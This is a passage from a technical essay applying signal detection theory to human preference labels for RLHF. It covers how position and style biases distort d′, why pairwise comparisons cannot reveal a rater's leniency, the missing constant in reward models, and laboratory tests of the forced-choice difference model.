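When formatting is balanced across correct and incorrect responses, the apparent d′ is 0.89. This is below the true value of 1 for the same reason that position bias lowers accuracy when the order is random. Every other mixture in the table gives an estimate further from 1. Natural data may not be balanced, because whatever makes a model answer correctly may also change how it writes.

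Swapping the slots does not correct for style bias. If the wrong response always has the formatting, the rater chooses the first slot on 58% of pairs when the correct response is first and on 42% when it is second. The formulas for H and F then give a b of zero and a d′ of 0.30.

### One regression for both biases

An analyst can estimate discrimination, position bias and style bias together with a probit regression, which predicts the probability of a yes-or-no outcome as Φ of a weighted sum. Psychologists already fit yes/no data this way, and the tutorial *Estimating Signal Detection Models with regression using the brms R package* (2017) takes them through it. For comparison labels, the outcome is whether the rater chose the first slot:

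P(first) = Φ(β₀ + β₁X + β₂S)

X is +1 if the first response is the correct one, −1 if the second is, and 0 if both are correct or both are wrong. S is the amount of style in the first response minus the amount in the second, for instance the difference in length or in the number of headings. The coefficients then translate directly into the quantities above:

- β₀ is b, the position bias.
- β₁ is d′/√2, so d′ = √2·β₁.
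- β₂ is the pull of one unit of style difference, also divided by √2.

When there is no style difference, the regression gives the same results as the formulas, because z(H) is β₀ + β₁ and z(F) is β₀ − β₁. For the rater in the style example, β₁ is 0.71 and β₂ is 0.49, and multiplying each by √2 gives the original values of 1 and 0.7. Pairs with X at 0 can't be used to calculate choice accuracy, but they still help estimate β₀ and β₂.

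The regression also gives a standard error for every coefficient, and analysts can fit a separate slope and intercept for each rater while using the other raters' data to inform each estimate. Separate intercepts would reveal opposite position biases that cancel in a pooled analysis. Separate style slopes matter just as much, since one rater who prefers long answers and another who dislikes them can average out to no style bias.

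When the two responses trade places, every term except the intercept has to change sign, because the probability of choosing the first slot must become the probability of choosing the second. This restricts which interactions an analyst can add. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether formatting features reinforce one another, for example whether bold text counts for more in an answer that already has headings. They multiplied the difference in bold text by the difference in headings, did the same for nine other pairs of features, and found no significant product after correcting for multiple tests. But such a product keeps its sign when the responses swap, so with balanced order its coefficient should be near zero whether or not the features reinforce one another. A sound test would multiply bold text by headings within each response and then take the difference. An analyst who suspects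 that large style gaps distract raters, as well as pulling them to one side, can add X multiplied by the absolute size of S, which also changes sign.

### What each coefficient needs from the data

Defining X requires known answers. Public leaderboards lack them for most votes, so they use the identities of the two models instead. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, fits a Bradley–Terry model in which each chatbot has a strength and adds terms for differences in length, headings, bold text and lists. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) uses the same kind of model, with a fixed intercept to capture any preference for the left-hand response and a term for the difference in loading time. Both regressions can estimate how much style affects votes after adjusting for each model's average strength, but they don't yield d′, because a strong model's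 answer may be the wrong one in any particular pair.

The order of the responses has to vary for the regression to separate bias from discrimination. If the correct response always comes first, X is always +1 and the regression can estimate only the sum β₀ + β₁. A rater who chooses the first slot 95% of the time in such data might have a d′ of 2.33 and no lean, or a d′ of 0.98 and a strong lean toward that slot.

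Estimating β₁ and β₂ separately requires style that varies independently of correctness. If the better response is always longer by about the same amount, S and X rise and fall together, and only the sum β₁ + β₂ can be estimated. In *JudgmentBench*, the higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original human comparisons. Annotators preferred it 66.9% of the time, which converts to a d′ of 0.62, but that figure combines discrimination with any effect of length. A few exceptions make separate estimates possible but imprecise. When the correct response has the style feature in 95% of pairs, an analyst needs roughly five times as many comparisons as in a balanced design to estimate either coefficient equally well. At 99.3%, the factor is about 36.

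Researchers can instead construct pairs that break the link between length and quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of AI models as evaluators, padded some responses with filler, which made them longer but no better, and truncated others, which left the longer version more complete. A judge that judges only by length should choose the longer version in both cases, while one that judges only by quality should choose it in the truncated pairs and be indifferent, or slightly prefer the shorter version, in the padded ones. In the regression, padded pairs have an X of about 0 and a large S, so they isolate β₂, while truncated pairs give the sum of β₁ and β₂.

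Style features are also correlated with one another. Zilinskas and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation difference in bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when their model included only formatting features, and with 11.0% higher odds when they added length and language to the model and fitted it to the same votes. Longer answers tend to contain more bold text, so the regression divides their shared association with winning differently depending on which features it includes. Reports of a style coefficient should therefore list the features held constant.

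### When a preference for style is a bias

Even a perfectly estimated β₂ describes only how much style affects the rater's choices. Calling that effect a bias requires a view about what the rater should have valued, and researchers disagree about that.

Many studies of preference labels treat style as a source of bias. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji) tested evaluators on deliberately flawed answers and described their ratings of the factually wrong ones as biased. *MedArena* (2026) modelled clinicians' votes between medical answers and classed length, headings, lists, bold text and citations as presentation, separate from informational quality. Scale AI adjusts its rankings to reflect capability and not "superficial aspects of presentation". This view is most convincing for features that can't improve an answer, such as loading time. Scale AI's users tended to prefer responses that took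 longer to load, and the company suggests they may have taken the wait as a sign of thoroughness.

Other features may make an answer better. A citation lets a clinician check a claim, and a longer answer may contain a step that the shorter one left out. Zilinskas and colleagues give two explanations that fit their votes equally well. Formatting may sway people regardless of content, in which case adjusting for it removes a bias, or better models may organise their answers more clearly, in which case adjusting also removes part of what made those answers better. They cannot tell from the votes how much each explanation contributes. Elsewhere, when asking why bold text and headings count for less in multi-turn conversations, they cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, in which headings, emphasis and similar cues helped people learn from instructional material. Learning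 from a text is not the same as choosing between two, but if a reader learned more from the clearer text, it would be odd to call their preference for it a bias.

Li and colleagues concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. They give the example of an answer that shows its reasoning, which tends to be both longer and better. The same worry applies to reward models, since *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that penalizing length can remove informative content. The paper that introduced the French dataset, *compar:IA* (2026), attributes many such effects to ordinary human judgment, not annotation errors, and considers style hard to separate from real preference.

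Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, offer a procedure for sorting features that predict human judgments of creative and professional writing. They discard a feature if it carries information from outside the text, such as the time of day when someone posted the text, if it matters only through its correlation with something else, or if a language model judges that it has no value. Their procedure would discard loading time because it comes from outside the text. Length and headings are part of the text, so whether the procedure keeps them may depend on the judgment of value, which is what the two sides were arguing about.

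The disagreement changes what d′ refers to. Suppose the rater from the style example sees two correct responses, one of them formatted, and picks the formatted one Φ(0.7/√2), or 69%, of the time. If formatting should not count, there is no right choice, and the 69% reflects a style bias of 0.7. If the developer asked for the clearer answer, and the formatting makes the response clearer, the same 69% is accuracy and converts to a d′ of 0.7 for clarity. Further analysis of the choices cannot determine which description is correct.

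Even when told to choose the correct response, a sensible rater might use style as a clue. If the formatted response was correct in two-thirds of the mixed pairs (one formatted, one plain) a rater has seen, an ideal observer with a d′ of 1 would give formatting an advantage of about 0.7. This raises accuracy on such pairs from 76% to 78%, but lowers it to 73% on a balanced set, where formatting doesn't predict correctness. The habit looks like a defect on the balanced set even though it helps in ordinary work. It becomes harmful there too if the clue stops working, which RLHF can cause by rewarding formatting in wrong answers as well as right ones. A developer who relies on these raters to catch errors in later models should therefore test them on balanced pairs.

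Developers can also take a position between the two camps by deciding how much style should count. In the example, formatting moves the rater 0.7 times as far as correctness does. If the developer thinks it should count 0.2 times as much, the bias is the remaining 0.5, and a rater who ignored formatting entirely would be biased in the opposite direction. Rater instructions rarely specify such a number. Ouyang and colleagues, for instance, gave their labelers an order of priority between helpfulness and truthfulness, which does not determine how large a gain in one should outweigh a small loss in the other. The analyst can at least report d′ for correctness with style held equal, which was 1.0 for this rater, next to the rater's accuracy on the original pairs. This d′ measures how well the rater can tell correct answers from incorrect ones, while the accuracy measures how often the labels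 favour correct answers and could correspond to a d′ anywhere from 0.30 to 1.70, depending on which answers had the formatting.

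## Why comparisons say nothing about leniency

Comparison labels corrected for position and style give a usable estimate of d′, but no correction lets an analyst estimate from them how readily a rater approves wrong answers. Two raters can produce statistically identical comparison labels even when one approves more than four times as many wrong answers as the other.

### The proof

With E₁ and E₂ as the evidence from the two responses, and k as the first slot's extra evidence, the rater picks the first response when

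E₁ + k > E₂

Judging one response alone, the same rater approves it when its evidence E exceeds the criterion λ:

E > λ

Suppose the rater becomes more generous, so that every response makes an impression stronger by a constant g. The comparison becomes E₁ + g + k > E₂ + g. The g cancels, so the rater makes the same choice on every pair. Single-answer judgments do change, because E + g > λ is equivalent to E > λ − g. The added generosity has the same effect as lowering the criterion by g. Moving the criterion doesn't affect comparisons either, since λ does not appear in the rule for choosing.

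The probability of any set of comparison labels therefore depends on d′, the position bias and the style bias, but not on λ. This makes λ unidentified, so collecting more comparison labels does not help distinguish a strict rater from a lenient one.

The proof assumes the rater is equally lenient toward both responses. A rater who is lenient only toward confident-sounding answers has a style bias, which does change choices. The proof also assumes the rater compares the two responses with each other. If the rater instead passed or failed each one against a criterion λ, and guessed when both got the same verdict, the choices would depend on λ. Even then, an analyst could not tell from low accuracy whether λ was badly placed or d′ was low.

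Psychometricians call this problem the missing origin, or zero point, of a scale. *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* (2004) explains that people may judge one item more positively than another whether both are attractive or neither is.

### Two raters with the same labels

Put the average evidence for wrong answers at 0 and for right answers at 1, so that d′ is 1. A strict rater has a criterion of 1.0 on this scale and a lenient rater has one of −0.5. (The criterion C used earlier is measured from the midpoint between the curves, which makes it 0.5 for the strict rater and −1.0 for the lenient one.)

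| | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|
| Approves a correct response | 50% | 93% |
| Approves an incorrect response | 16% | 69% |
| Would approve both responses in a mixed pair | 8% | 65% |
| Would approve neither response in a mixed pair | 42% | 2% |
| Chooses the correct response from a mixed pair | 76% | 76% |

The approval rates for wrong answers are 1 − Φ(1.0) and 1 − Φ(−0.5). Choice accuracy depends only on d′, so it is Φ(1/√2) for both raters. The two middle rows assume that the evidence from the two responses is independent.

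If a developer hired both people to screen answers before release, the lenient one would let through over four times as many errors, even though both would have scored the same on a qualifying test made of comparisons. The constant missing from comparisons can also come from the language model. Wen and colleagues found that student programmers approved more wrong programs after the model was trained with RLHF. If part of that rise came from right and wrong programs looking more convincing by the same amount, comparisons between two programs from the new model would not have detected that part. Comparing a program from the new model with one from the old model could reveal the shift, because it would affect only one of the two programs.

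### Why b is not leniency

In a comparison, H and F are the rates of choosing the first slot, so position bias, b = [z(H) + z(F)]/2, describes a preference for a slot. The criterion, C = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2, differs only in sign. Software that calculates C from hits and false alarms will therefore return a number for comparison labels too, and an analyst could easily mistake it for strictness. If the two responses are swapped, a position bias helps the other response, whereas leniency would raise approval of both responses in either order. The rater with the strong lean in the previous section, whose b was 0.95, could be as strict or as lenient as anyone.

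Düvel and Kopiez (2022), in *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory*, advise researchers to choose a design that can measure the kind of bias they care about. In 2AFC, an observer who knows that each pair contains one item of each class must classify both correctly or both incorrectly, and so cannot favour one class. C calculated over all the items is therefore zero for every observer.

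Broadway and Engle (2011), in *Individual Differences in Working Memory Capacity and Temporal Discrimination*, asked people which of two time intervals lasted longer, and counted correct answers as hits and errors as false alarms. Those two proportions add up to one, so their z values cancel and the criterion C should be zero for everybody. They still reported a significant difference in C between people with high and low working memory capacity, presumably because of rounding or the handling of perfect scores. They declined to interpret it, citing Macmillan and Creelman's view that C has no reasonable interpretation in 2AFC.

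### Choosing between two wrong answers

Lesmes and colleagues simulated observers responding to blank stimuli. When each trial had one blank, the observers answered "yes" 2.5%, 10% or 40% of the time, depending on their criteria. When each forced-choice trial had a blank in both intervals, observers with an interval bias picked the second interval 30% or 70% of the time, depending only on that bias.

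A pair of wrong answers resembles the trial with two blanks, because neither response has the correctness the rater is looking for. Wrong answers still differ, so the label records which one impressed the rater more, along with any bias towards the first or second position. This can be useful when one answer is nearly right and the other is a wild guess. But if both responses wrongly call 221 prime and only one presents its reasoning in a tidy list, the label mostly reflects the list's appeal.

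The choice does not show whether the rater would have accepted the winner. The winner is the response with more evidence, so it fails the criterion only when both responses do. For two wrong answers of equal average evidence, both fail 71% of the time (0.84²) for the strict rater and 10% of the time (0.31²) for the lenient one. The strict rater would therefore approve 29% of the wrong answers they chose and the lenient rater 90%, although their labels would look the same.

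### The missing constant in reward models

A reward model trained on these labels has the same gap. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, with y₊ for the chosen response and y₋ for the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss on one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

Adding any function of the prompt alone, c(x), to the reward r(x, y) raises the scores of both responses in a pair by the same amount, so their difference and the loss on every comparison do not change. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) prove this in *Poolwise* and note that accuracy on pairs and the ranking of responses within a prompt are also unaffected. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device".

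The constant can be different for every prompt, because raters only compare responses to the same prompt. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all of the model's scores by the same amount, which left the differences between prompts undetermined. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes its scores unique by requiring them to sum to zero. This convention adds no information about whether any item is good.

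The gap does no harm in much of RLHF. Because c(x) adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, it changes neither which response scores highest nor the ideal outcome of reinforcement learning. The gap matters when someone compares scores across prompts or uses a score as a pass mark. Suppose two wrong answers about 221 score 3 and 2, while two right answers to another question score 1 and 0. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring responses as training data would keep both wrong answers. Lowering the scores for 221 to −1 and −2 would fit the comparison labels equally well, but the developer would then keep both right answers.

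In practice, a network's weights serve all prompts at once, so c(x) isn't arbitrary. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used each of six reward models to score 1,512 responses to 378 prompts and kept the top 30%. They then repeated the selection after subtracting the model's average score on separately generated reference responses to the same prompt. This lowered the average human rating of the kept responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. For the three models trained only on comparisons, the drop was 0.15 to 0.33 points. Their scores therefore contained useful information about the level of each prompt, even though the comparison loss doesn't ensure this.

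Training on ratings does determine the constant, because shifting a prompt's scores away from its ratings increases the error. In a matched experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models with and without a term that ties each prompt's average score to its average rating. With the larger of two model sizes, the term raised the rating of the selected responses by 0.12 points, although accuracy within prompts was slightly lower (75.3% against 76.1%). Scores trained on ratings use the raters' own scale, so they include any leniency the raters share.

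A "chosen" label means only that the rater preferred one response to the other. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, observe that researchers often treat the chosen response as desirable, and that a system that returns the best of several candidates may only be returning the least bad one.

### What an added response option would identify

Developers can recover some of the missing information by changing the rating task. The table shows what the strict and lenient raters would record about wrong answers under four changes, again assuming independent evidence. The tie row assumes that a rater declares a tie when the two responses' evidence differs by less than 0.5.

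| Added to the comparison | What the rater does | Strict rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Picks the first of two wrong answers | 50% | 50% |
| Tie option | Declares two wrong answers tied | 28% | 28% |
| Anchor with average evidence of 0.5 | Prefers a wrong answer to the anchor | 36% | 36% |
| "Neither is acceptable" | Rejects both of two wrong answers | 71% | 10% |
| Single-answer judgment | Approves a wrong answer | 16% | 69% |

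**A tie option** lets us estimate how large a difference a rater needs before naming a winner. Generosity towards both responses cancels out here too, so the raters in the table would declare ties between two right answers as often as between two wrong ones. A tie therefore does not show whether both responses are good or both are bad. The tie rate also depends on how willing the rater is to use the option. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025), AI judges chose it for only 2% to 7% of pairs that the researchers had matched in quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) left the option out so that annotators would look harder for small differences.

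An anchor is a response of known quality that the rater compares with the others. These comparisons show how much better or worse each response is than the anchor, and if the anchors for different prompts are equally good, they put the scores for those prompts on one scale. They don't measure the rater's leniency, because a more generous rater would rate the anchor higher too. A rater who prefers a response to a mediocre anchor might approve both or neither. If the developer has checked that the anchor only just meets a written standard, a preference for a response over the anchor is evidence that the response meets that standard, whatever the rater's own standard is.

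The anchor's quality has to be known, and generating anchors automatically does not guarantee that. In *Poolwise*, reference responses served as anchors for the reward models, and the loss from subtracting their scores depended on which language model wrote the references. The subtraction also moved selections away from prompts whose candidate responses were rated higher. If a model writes better references for easy prompts, subtracting the reference score removes a real difference in quality.

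A developer who knows which answers are wrong can estimate a rater's criterion by adding a "neither is acceptable" option. Suppose the rater rejects both responses in a share s of the pairs where both are wrong. If the evidence for the two responses is independent, the criterion is λ = z(√s), so a share of 71% gives a criterion of 1.0. If the evidence is positively correlated, the rater will reject both responses more often, and the formula will overestimate their strictness.

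Rho and Lee build this option into a reward model. The labeller picks one of the responses or rejects them all, and the score of a response is the log of the odds that the labeller picks it over rejecting everything. A score above zero means the response clears the labeller's threshold for that prompt, so the arbitrary constant c(x) disappears. The score still combines the quality of the response with the strictness of the labeller, so a score of −1 could reflect a poor response or a demanding labeller. A choice also doesn't show whether the losing response would have passed. Rho and Lee tested the method only on simulated labels.

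The "neither" labels have to stay in the data in their natural proportion because, as Rho and Lee show, resampling them shifts every score. If a developer discards half of them, every score rises by log 2, or 0.69, and a response that labellers would pick over rejection only one time in three appears borderline. Wang and colleagues excluded all of their "Neither response is valid" labels. That option was meant for pairs so bad that naming a winner was pointless, so even if kept, those labels would have identified a much lower threshold than the one for approving an answer.

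Having the rater judge each response separately gives H and F directly, and from them d′ and the criterion. In a mixed pair, the rater can approve only the correct response, only the incorrect one, both, or neither, the four results that Düvel and Kopiez set out for their paired design. Their significance test for discrimination uses the first two. The other two show leniency most clearly, but in a comparison the rater has to pick one response even in those cases, so they are recorded as ordinary preferences.

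Düvel and Kopiez recommend judging items singly when people normally encounter them singly. In their example, 177 listeners heard recordings of guitar music one at a time and decided whether the sound came from an original amplifier or a digital simulation, because people listening to music rarely have both versions to compare. Chatbot users also usually see only one answer. The single-item design needs slightly more participants than 2AFC to detect the same effect. A developer should also keep a rater's judgments of two answers to the same prompt well apart, since a rater who has just read one may judge the next by comparison with it.

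Single-answer judgments still cannot distinguish a rater who is impressed by everything from one with low standards, because approval depends only on λ − g. A developer who wants to know how many wrong answers raters will approve can treat those two raters as the same.

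## Laboratory tests of the forced-choice model

The conversion to d′, the correction for position bias and the proof that leniency cancels all assume the difference model. Psychophysicists can test that assumption because they control what appears in each trial, know the right answer, and can run one person through thousands of trials. The model has passed some of these tests and failed others.

### Bias and the √2 advantage

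Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, tested four common claims about 2AFC tasks in which the two items appear one after the other. Two are that the task is unbiased and that its structure does not itself change an observer's sensitivity. The other two concern the √2 advantage of comparisons over single-item judgments, which the difference model predicts.

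Yeshurun and colleagues reanalysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories and then ran their own. Observers chose between two intervals in one task, and in a second task with the same timing they gave a separate yes/no judgment on each interval. The separate judgments help to show how observers perceived each interval before combining them. The researchers found little evidence that the two-interval task is unbiased or that it leaves sensitivity unchanged, and they rejected both √2 claims for their own experiment. An analyst who uses the √2 factor to predict single-answer accuracy from comparisons is relying on a ratio that failed a direct test.

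A real bias can be too small to change an experiment's conclusions. *The empirical characteristics of human pattern vision defy theoretically-driven expectations* reports a set of vision experiments in which observers' bias towards one side of the screen averaged −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.17. Recalculating the results with a model that allowed for bias did not change the conclusions.

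### Observers who cannot decide

Some position bias may come from guessing. In *The difference model with guessing explains interval bias*, García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2010) proposed that observers guess when the difference between two items is too small to judge, and that these guesses favor one slot. The usual explanation is that the preference affects every trial, like the extra evidence k in the formulas for H and F.

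Suppose a rater has a d′ of 1, is undecided whenever the evidence for the two responses differs by less than one standard deviation, and then guesses the first slot 80% of the time. On mixed pairs, the evidence clearly favours the correct response 50% of the time and the wrong one 8% of the time, and the rater is undecided on the other 42%. After the guesses, the rater picks the first slot on 84% of pairs when it holds the correct response and on 42% when it does not. The formulas give a d′ of 0.85 and a b of 0.38 for these rates. A rater who had those values and was never undecided would produce the same two rates, so more forced choices on such pairs would not show which account is right.

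Psychophysicists have more information because they vary the strength of the stimulus and fit a whole curve. Even so, *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) shows that the two models fit such data indistinguishably but give meaningfully different estimates of sensory parameters, even when the data show no order effect. If the rater above guessed evenly between the slots, b would be 0 and the formulas would give a d′ of 0.79.

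A "cannot tell" response separates the two accounts because the rater no longer has to guess. The analyst then has the share of all mixed pairs on which the rater names the correct response (R) and the share on which the rater names the wrong one (W). If the rater has no other lean,

d′ = [z(R) − z(W)]/√2

half-width of the undecided zone = −[z(R) + z(W)]/√2

For the rater above, R is 50% and W is 8%, and both formulas correctly return 1. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana had observers record their guesses in a detection task and found no interval bias once they separated out the guesses. Their 2011 reanalysis of published data that included an "undecided" response also supported the indecision model.

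The calculation has to include the undecided pairs. If a developer discarded them, this rater would be right on 86% of the remaining pairs, which converts to a d′ of 1.55. Bai and colleagues dropped the weakest preferences, which is a sensible way to clean training data. But if many of the dropped labels were guesses, accuracy on the remaining labels would overstate how well the crowdworkers discriminate.

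### How observers combine two items

An observer might also decide without subtracting. The table shows the accuracy of a rater with a d′ of 1 under four decision rules. Rules that need a criterion use the midpoint, and the undecided zone is the same as above.

| Decision rule | What the rater does | Accuracy on mixed pairs | d′ from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference | Picks the response with more evidence | 76% | 1.00 |
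| Difference with guessing | Same, but guesses when the gap is small | 71% | 0.79 |
| Double detection | Passes or fails each response, and guesses if the verdicts match | 69% | 0.71 |
| Single interval | Judges one response and ignores the other | 69% | 0.71 |

A rater who follows either of the last two rules gains nothing from seeing a pair, so the √2 advantage disappears. Under double detection, the rater's choices also depend on the criterion.

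Pritchett and Murray (2015), in *Classification images reveal decision variables and strategies in forced choice tasks*, estimated the evidence on individual trials. They added random noise to every pixel of their images, which by chance made some regions brighter on some trials. They related these fluctuations to an observer's responses to map the regions that influenced that observer. They then estimated the evidence from each image by multiplying it by the map, pixel by pixel, and summing the results. This let them plot how often the observer gave each response for every combination of evidence from the two images.

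In their first experiment, three observers each completed 9,900 trials, judging whether a black or a white disk had come first and getting feedback after every trial. The researchers discarded a fourth observer, whose performance deteriorated sharply. The difference model predicted held-out responses better than double detection or the single-interval rule did. Adding an undecided zone did not improve the predictions, and the best estimate of its width was zero for all three observers. The upper ends of the 95% intervals for the width were 0.29, 0.25 and 0, and the estimated evidence had a typical blur of 0.25, so the method could have missed a small zone. The results are still evidence against a large zone, at least in practised observers who get feedback.

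None of the four rules fitted the second experiment, in which nine observers completed about 10,000 trials each. They saw two disks side by side for a fifth of a second and chose the brighter one, again with feedback. When the evidence from both disks was weak, observers needed a larger difference to choose reliably. Pritchett and Murray reproduced this pattern by simulating an observer who follows the difference model but also monitors irrelevant locations, whose noise interferes most with weak signals. Greater noise at low levels of evidence, or a threshold that weak signals fail to pass, would also explain it.

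This complicates the proof that a rater's generosity cancels out in comparisons. If generosity strengthened both impressions before the stage that degrades weak signals, the rater would choose more reliably between poor responses. An analyst who saw only the choices would mistake the improvement for better discrimination, so the comparisons would still not reveal the rater's criterion.

### Choices that depend on earlier trials

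In *Contradictory Behavioral Biases Result from the Influence of Past Stimuli on Perception* (2014), Raviv, Lieder and colleagues had listeners compare a 1,000 Hz reference tone with another tone and say which was higher. Changing which tones people heard reversed an order effect, whereas the formulas treat position bias as fixed.

| Experiment | Listeners | Correct when the reference came first | Correct when the reference came second |
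|---|---|---|---|
| Other tone always higher than the reference | 49 | 75.5% | 83.9% |
| Other tone higher or lower | 152 | 84.4% | 76.2% |

Raviv and colleagues explain both results by supposing that the memory of the first tone drifts towards the average of the tones heard so far. If the other tones lie on both sides of the reference, that average is close to the reference. A reference heard first is then remembered well, while the memory of any other tone heard first drifts towards the reference, which makes the difference harder to hear. If the other tones are always higher, the average lies above the reference, so a reference heard first seems closer to the second tone than it is. When the reference comes second, the drift helps on difficult trials because it raises the remembered pitch of the higher tone. The researchers took the influence of past tones from an earlier experiment with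 150 people and fitted only a noise level for each new participant. The resulting model accounted for both results.

The average rates give a bias b of 0.15 towards calling the first tone higher in the first experiment and −0.04 in the second. A b estimated on one batch of pairs may therefore not apply to a batch with a different mix of items.

Feedback can create another bias of this kind. *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning* (Jones, Moore and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments in which 55 people practised listening tasks over multiple days. In forced choice, the listeners favoured whichever response had been correct on previous trials, rather than one response throughout. This bias lowers accuracy but leaves b close to zero, as with raters whose leans cancel. The bias shrank with practice, and the researchers attribute at least 13% of the apparent learning on one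 forced-choice task to that reduction.

### Recognition memory

Recognition memory tasks are somewhat closer to reading than detecting faint tones and disks is, because words and pictures differ in ways that the experimenter does not fully control. People study a set of items and then take a yes/no test, in which they say whether they studied each item, or a forced-choice test, in which they pick the studied item from a pair. If the difference model holds, performance on one test should predict performance on the other.

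Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, fitted several sets of models to both kinds of test and concluded that the traditional signal detection model distorts estimates of accuracy. They needed models with two factors to separate memory from response bias. Under those models, memory was equally accurate on both tests, which suggests that the difference in accuracy between the formats came from how researchers measured memory.

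*Testing signal-detection models of yes/no and two-alternative forced-choice recognition memory* (Jang, Wixted and Huber, 2009) compares how well three models account for both tests. The first assumes a single continuous memory strength whose spread differs between old and new items. The second adds a roughly all-or-none recollection process, and the third treats the old items as a mixture of two groups with different average strengths. When the researchers fitted both tests together and penalised extra parameters, the unequal-spread model gave the best account.

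Jang and colleagues' result weakens the case that a second memory process is needed, but it does not restore the simple conversion, because the d′ formulas for the two tasks assume equal spread and their preferred model has unequal spread. A similar question arises when raters read model output. A rater who notices that the list of divisors for 221 omits 13 may know that the answer is wrong, which resembles recollection, whereas a rater who finds the list vaguely unconvincing has weak evidence. A single d′ describes the second rater better than the first.

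More recent memory studies find that forced choice gives higher scores than the formulas predict. *Declines in Representational Quality and Strategic Retrieval Processes* tested younger and older adults in both formats, and d′ was higher in forced choice for both groups. Leaving out the √2 correction would by itself produce such a gap, so raw percentages are a safer check. In *Executive function and high ambiguity perceptual discrimination contribute to individual differences*, younger adults were right on 84% of forced-choice trials. On the yes/no test they recognised 80% of old items and wrongly accepted 35% of new ones. That gives a d′ of about 1.23, from which the difference model predicts 81% in forced choice. The gap is small, and the order in which people took the tests affected the difference between the formats. If the researchers paired studied items with similar new ones, positive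 correlation within pairs would also produce a gap in this direction.

In *Measuring memory is harder than you think*, Brady, Robinson and colleagues (2022) argue that forced choice should be the default test for researchers who want to know only whose memory is better, or which condition gives stronger memories. In their example, Tim and John each see 1,000 old and 1,000 new objects. Tim calls 900 of the old objects and 500 of the new ones "old", which gives a d′ of 1.28. John is more cautious and calls 800 and 150 "old", which gives a d′ of 1.88. Other popular measures also favour John. But if Tim became as cautious as John, he would call 850 old objects and only 100 new ones "old", and his d′ would be 2.32.

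Brady and colleagues built the example so that Tim would recognise more old objects than John at any given false-alarm rate. Tim's ROC curve therefore lies above John's, and by Green's theorem he would also score higher in forced choice if he were unbiased. The yes/no data are misleading here because they give only one point on each person's curve, and calculating d′ fills in the rest by assuming normal distributions with equal spread. For studies that need single-item judgments, such as those on eyewitness identification, Brady and colleagues recommend measuring the whole ROC curve. A developer who collects single-answer judgments could do this by asking raters to rate their confidence on a scale with several levels.

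Forced choice would still not show that Tim accepted half of the new objects. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* describes the same limit in vision. Asking which of two gratings tilts further clockwise measures how finely people distinguish tilts, but not whether a vertical grating looks tilted to them.

### Telling two things apart and preferring one

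Knowing exactly how well people can tell two options apart does not reveal which one they prefer. In *Perceptual Differences and Preferences in Speech Enhancement*, Jepsen and Jensen (2026) measured discrimination and preference separately for four systems that remove noise from speech recordings, using 92 volunteers. In a triangle test, listeners heard three clips of the same utterance, two of them identical, and picked the odd one out. In a preference test, they heard two versions and chose the one they would prefer for everyday listening, or "no preference".

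Listeners picked the odd clip correctly on about 70% of trials, compared with the one in three expected by chance, and they were above chance for every pair of systems. In the preference test, they expressed a preference on 68% of trials, but for some pairs the preferences had no consistent direction. On average, listeners liked one system's output as much as the clean recordings it was meant to imitate, although they could tell the two apart better than chance.

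The researchers describe decisiveness as slightly lower than discriminability, but the two percentages are on different scales, because a listener who hears no difference still gets a third of the triangle trials right. If listeners either heard the difference or guessed, they heard it on about 55% of trials, less often than they stated a preference. Some of those preferences may therefore have had little to do with any difference between the clips, although remembering three clips is also harder than comparing two.

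A 50% choice rate on RLHF comparisons can mean that raters see no difference, or that they see it clearly and disagree about which response is better. A "no preference" option does not fully separate these cases, since raters may also choose it when they see a difference but do not care about it. A developer who wants the "cannot tell" answer of the indecision model should ask which response is correct and let raters say that they cannot tell.

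### What carries over to raters of long responses

Pritchett and Murray's first experiment supported the difference model, but this result probably transfers least well to preference labeling. Their observers saw each disk for half a second, so attending to both took little effort. Reading two long responses carefully takes more effort, and a rater may read one, find it acceptable and barely look at the other. That rater would be following the single-interval rule and would lose the √2 advantage. Pritchett and Murray found that seemingly minor changes to a task altered the pattern of decisions, and they recommend investigating strategies case by case.

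Developers should also expect worse results than those in the laboratory, because RLHF raters usually cannot learn which of their choices were wrong. The observers in the clearest test of the difference model had thousands of trials with feedback to learn the best strategy, and the listeners in Jones and colleagues' study lost some of their bias through similar practice. Without feedback, raters cannot favour the slot that was last correct, but they may still repeat or alternate their own choices. An analyst can check this by adding the slot of the rater's previous choice to the probit regression, if the dataset records who gave each label and in what order.

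Rereading should reduce the memory effects that Raviv and colleagues found. If a rater relies on memory, an unusually good first response may seem more ordinary by the time they finish the second. With both responses on the screen, the rater can look back, but may not.

Rereading also creates a problem that tones and disks don't have. The difference model assumes that a response gives the same evidence whether or not the other one is there. But a rater who reads "221 = 13 × 17" can check the product in a few seconds, and then knows that a tidy list of reasons why 221 is prime must be wrong. The same rater might have approved the list if they had seen it alone. Comparing the two responses adds evidence that neither provides alone, so the gain need not equal √2. It could be much larger on questions where one answer exposes the other's mistake, and absent where both answers need outside knowledge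 to check.

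## Experiments that vary order, style and correctness

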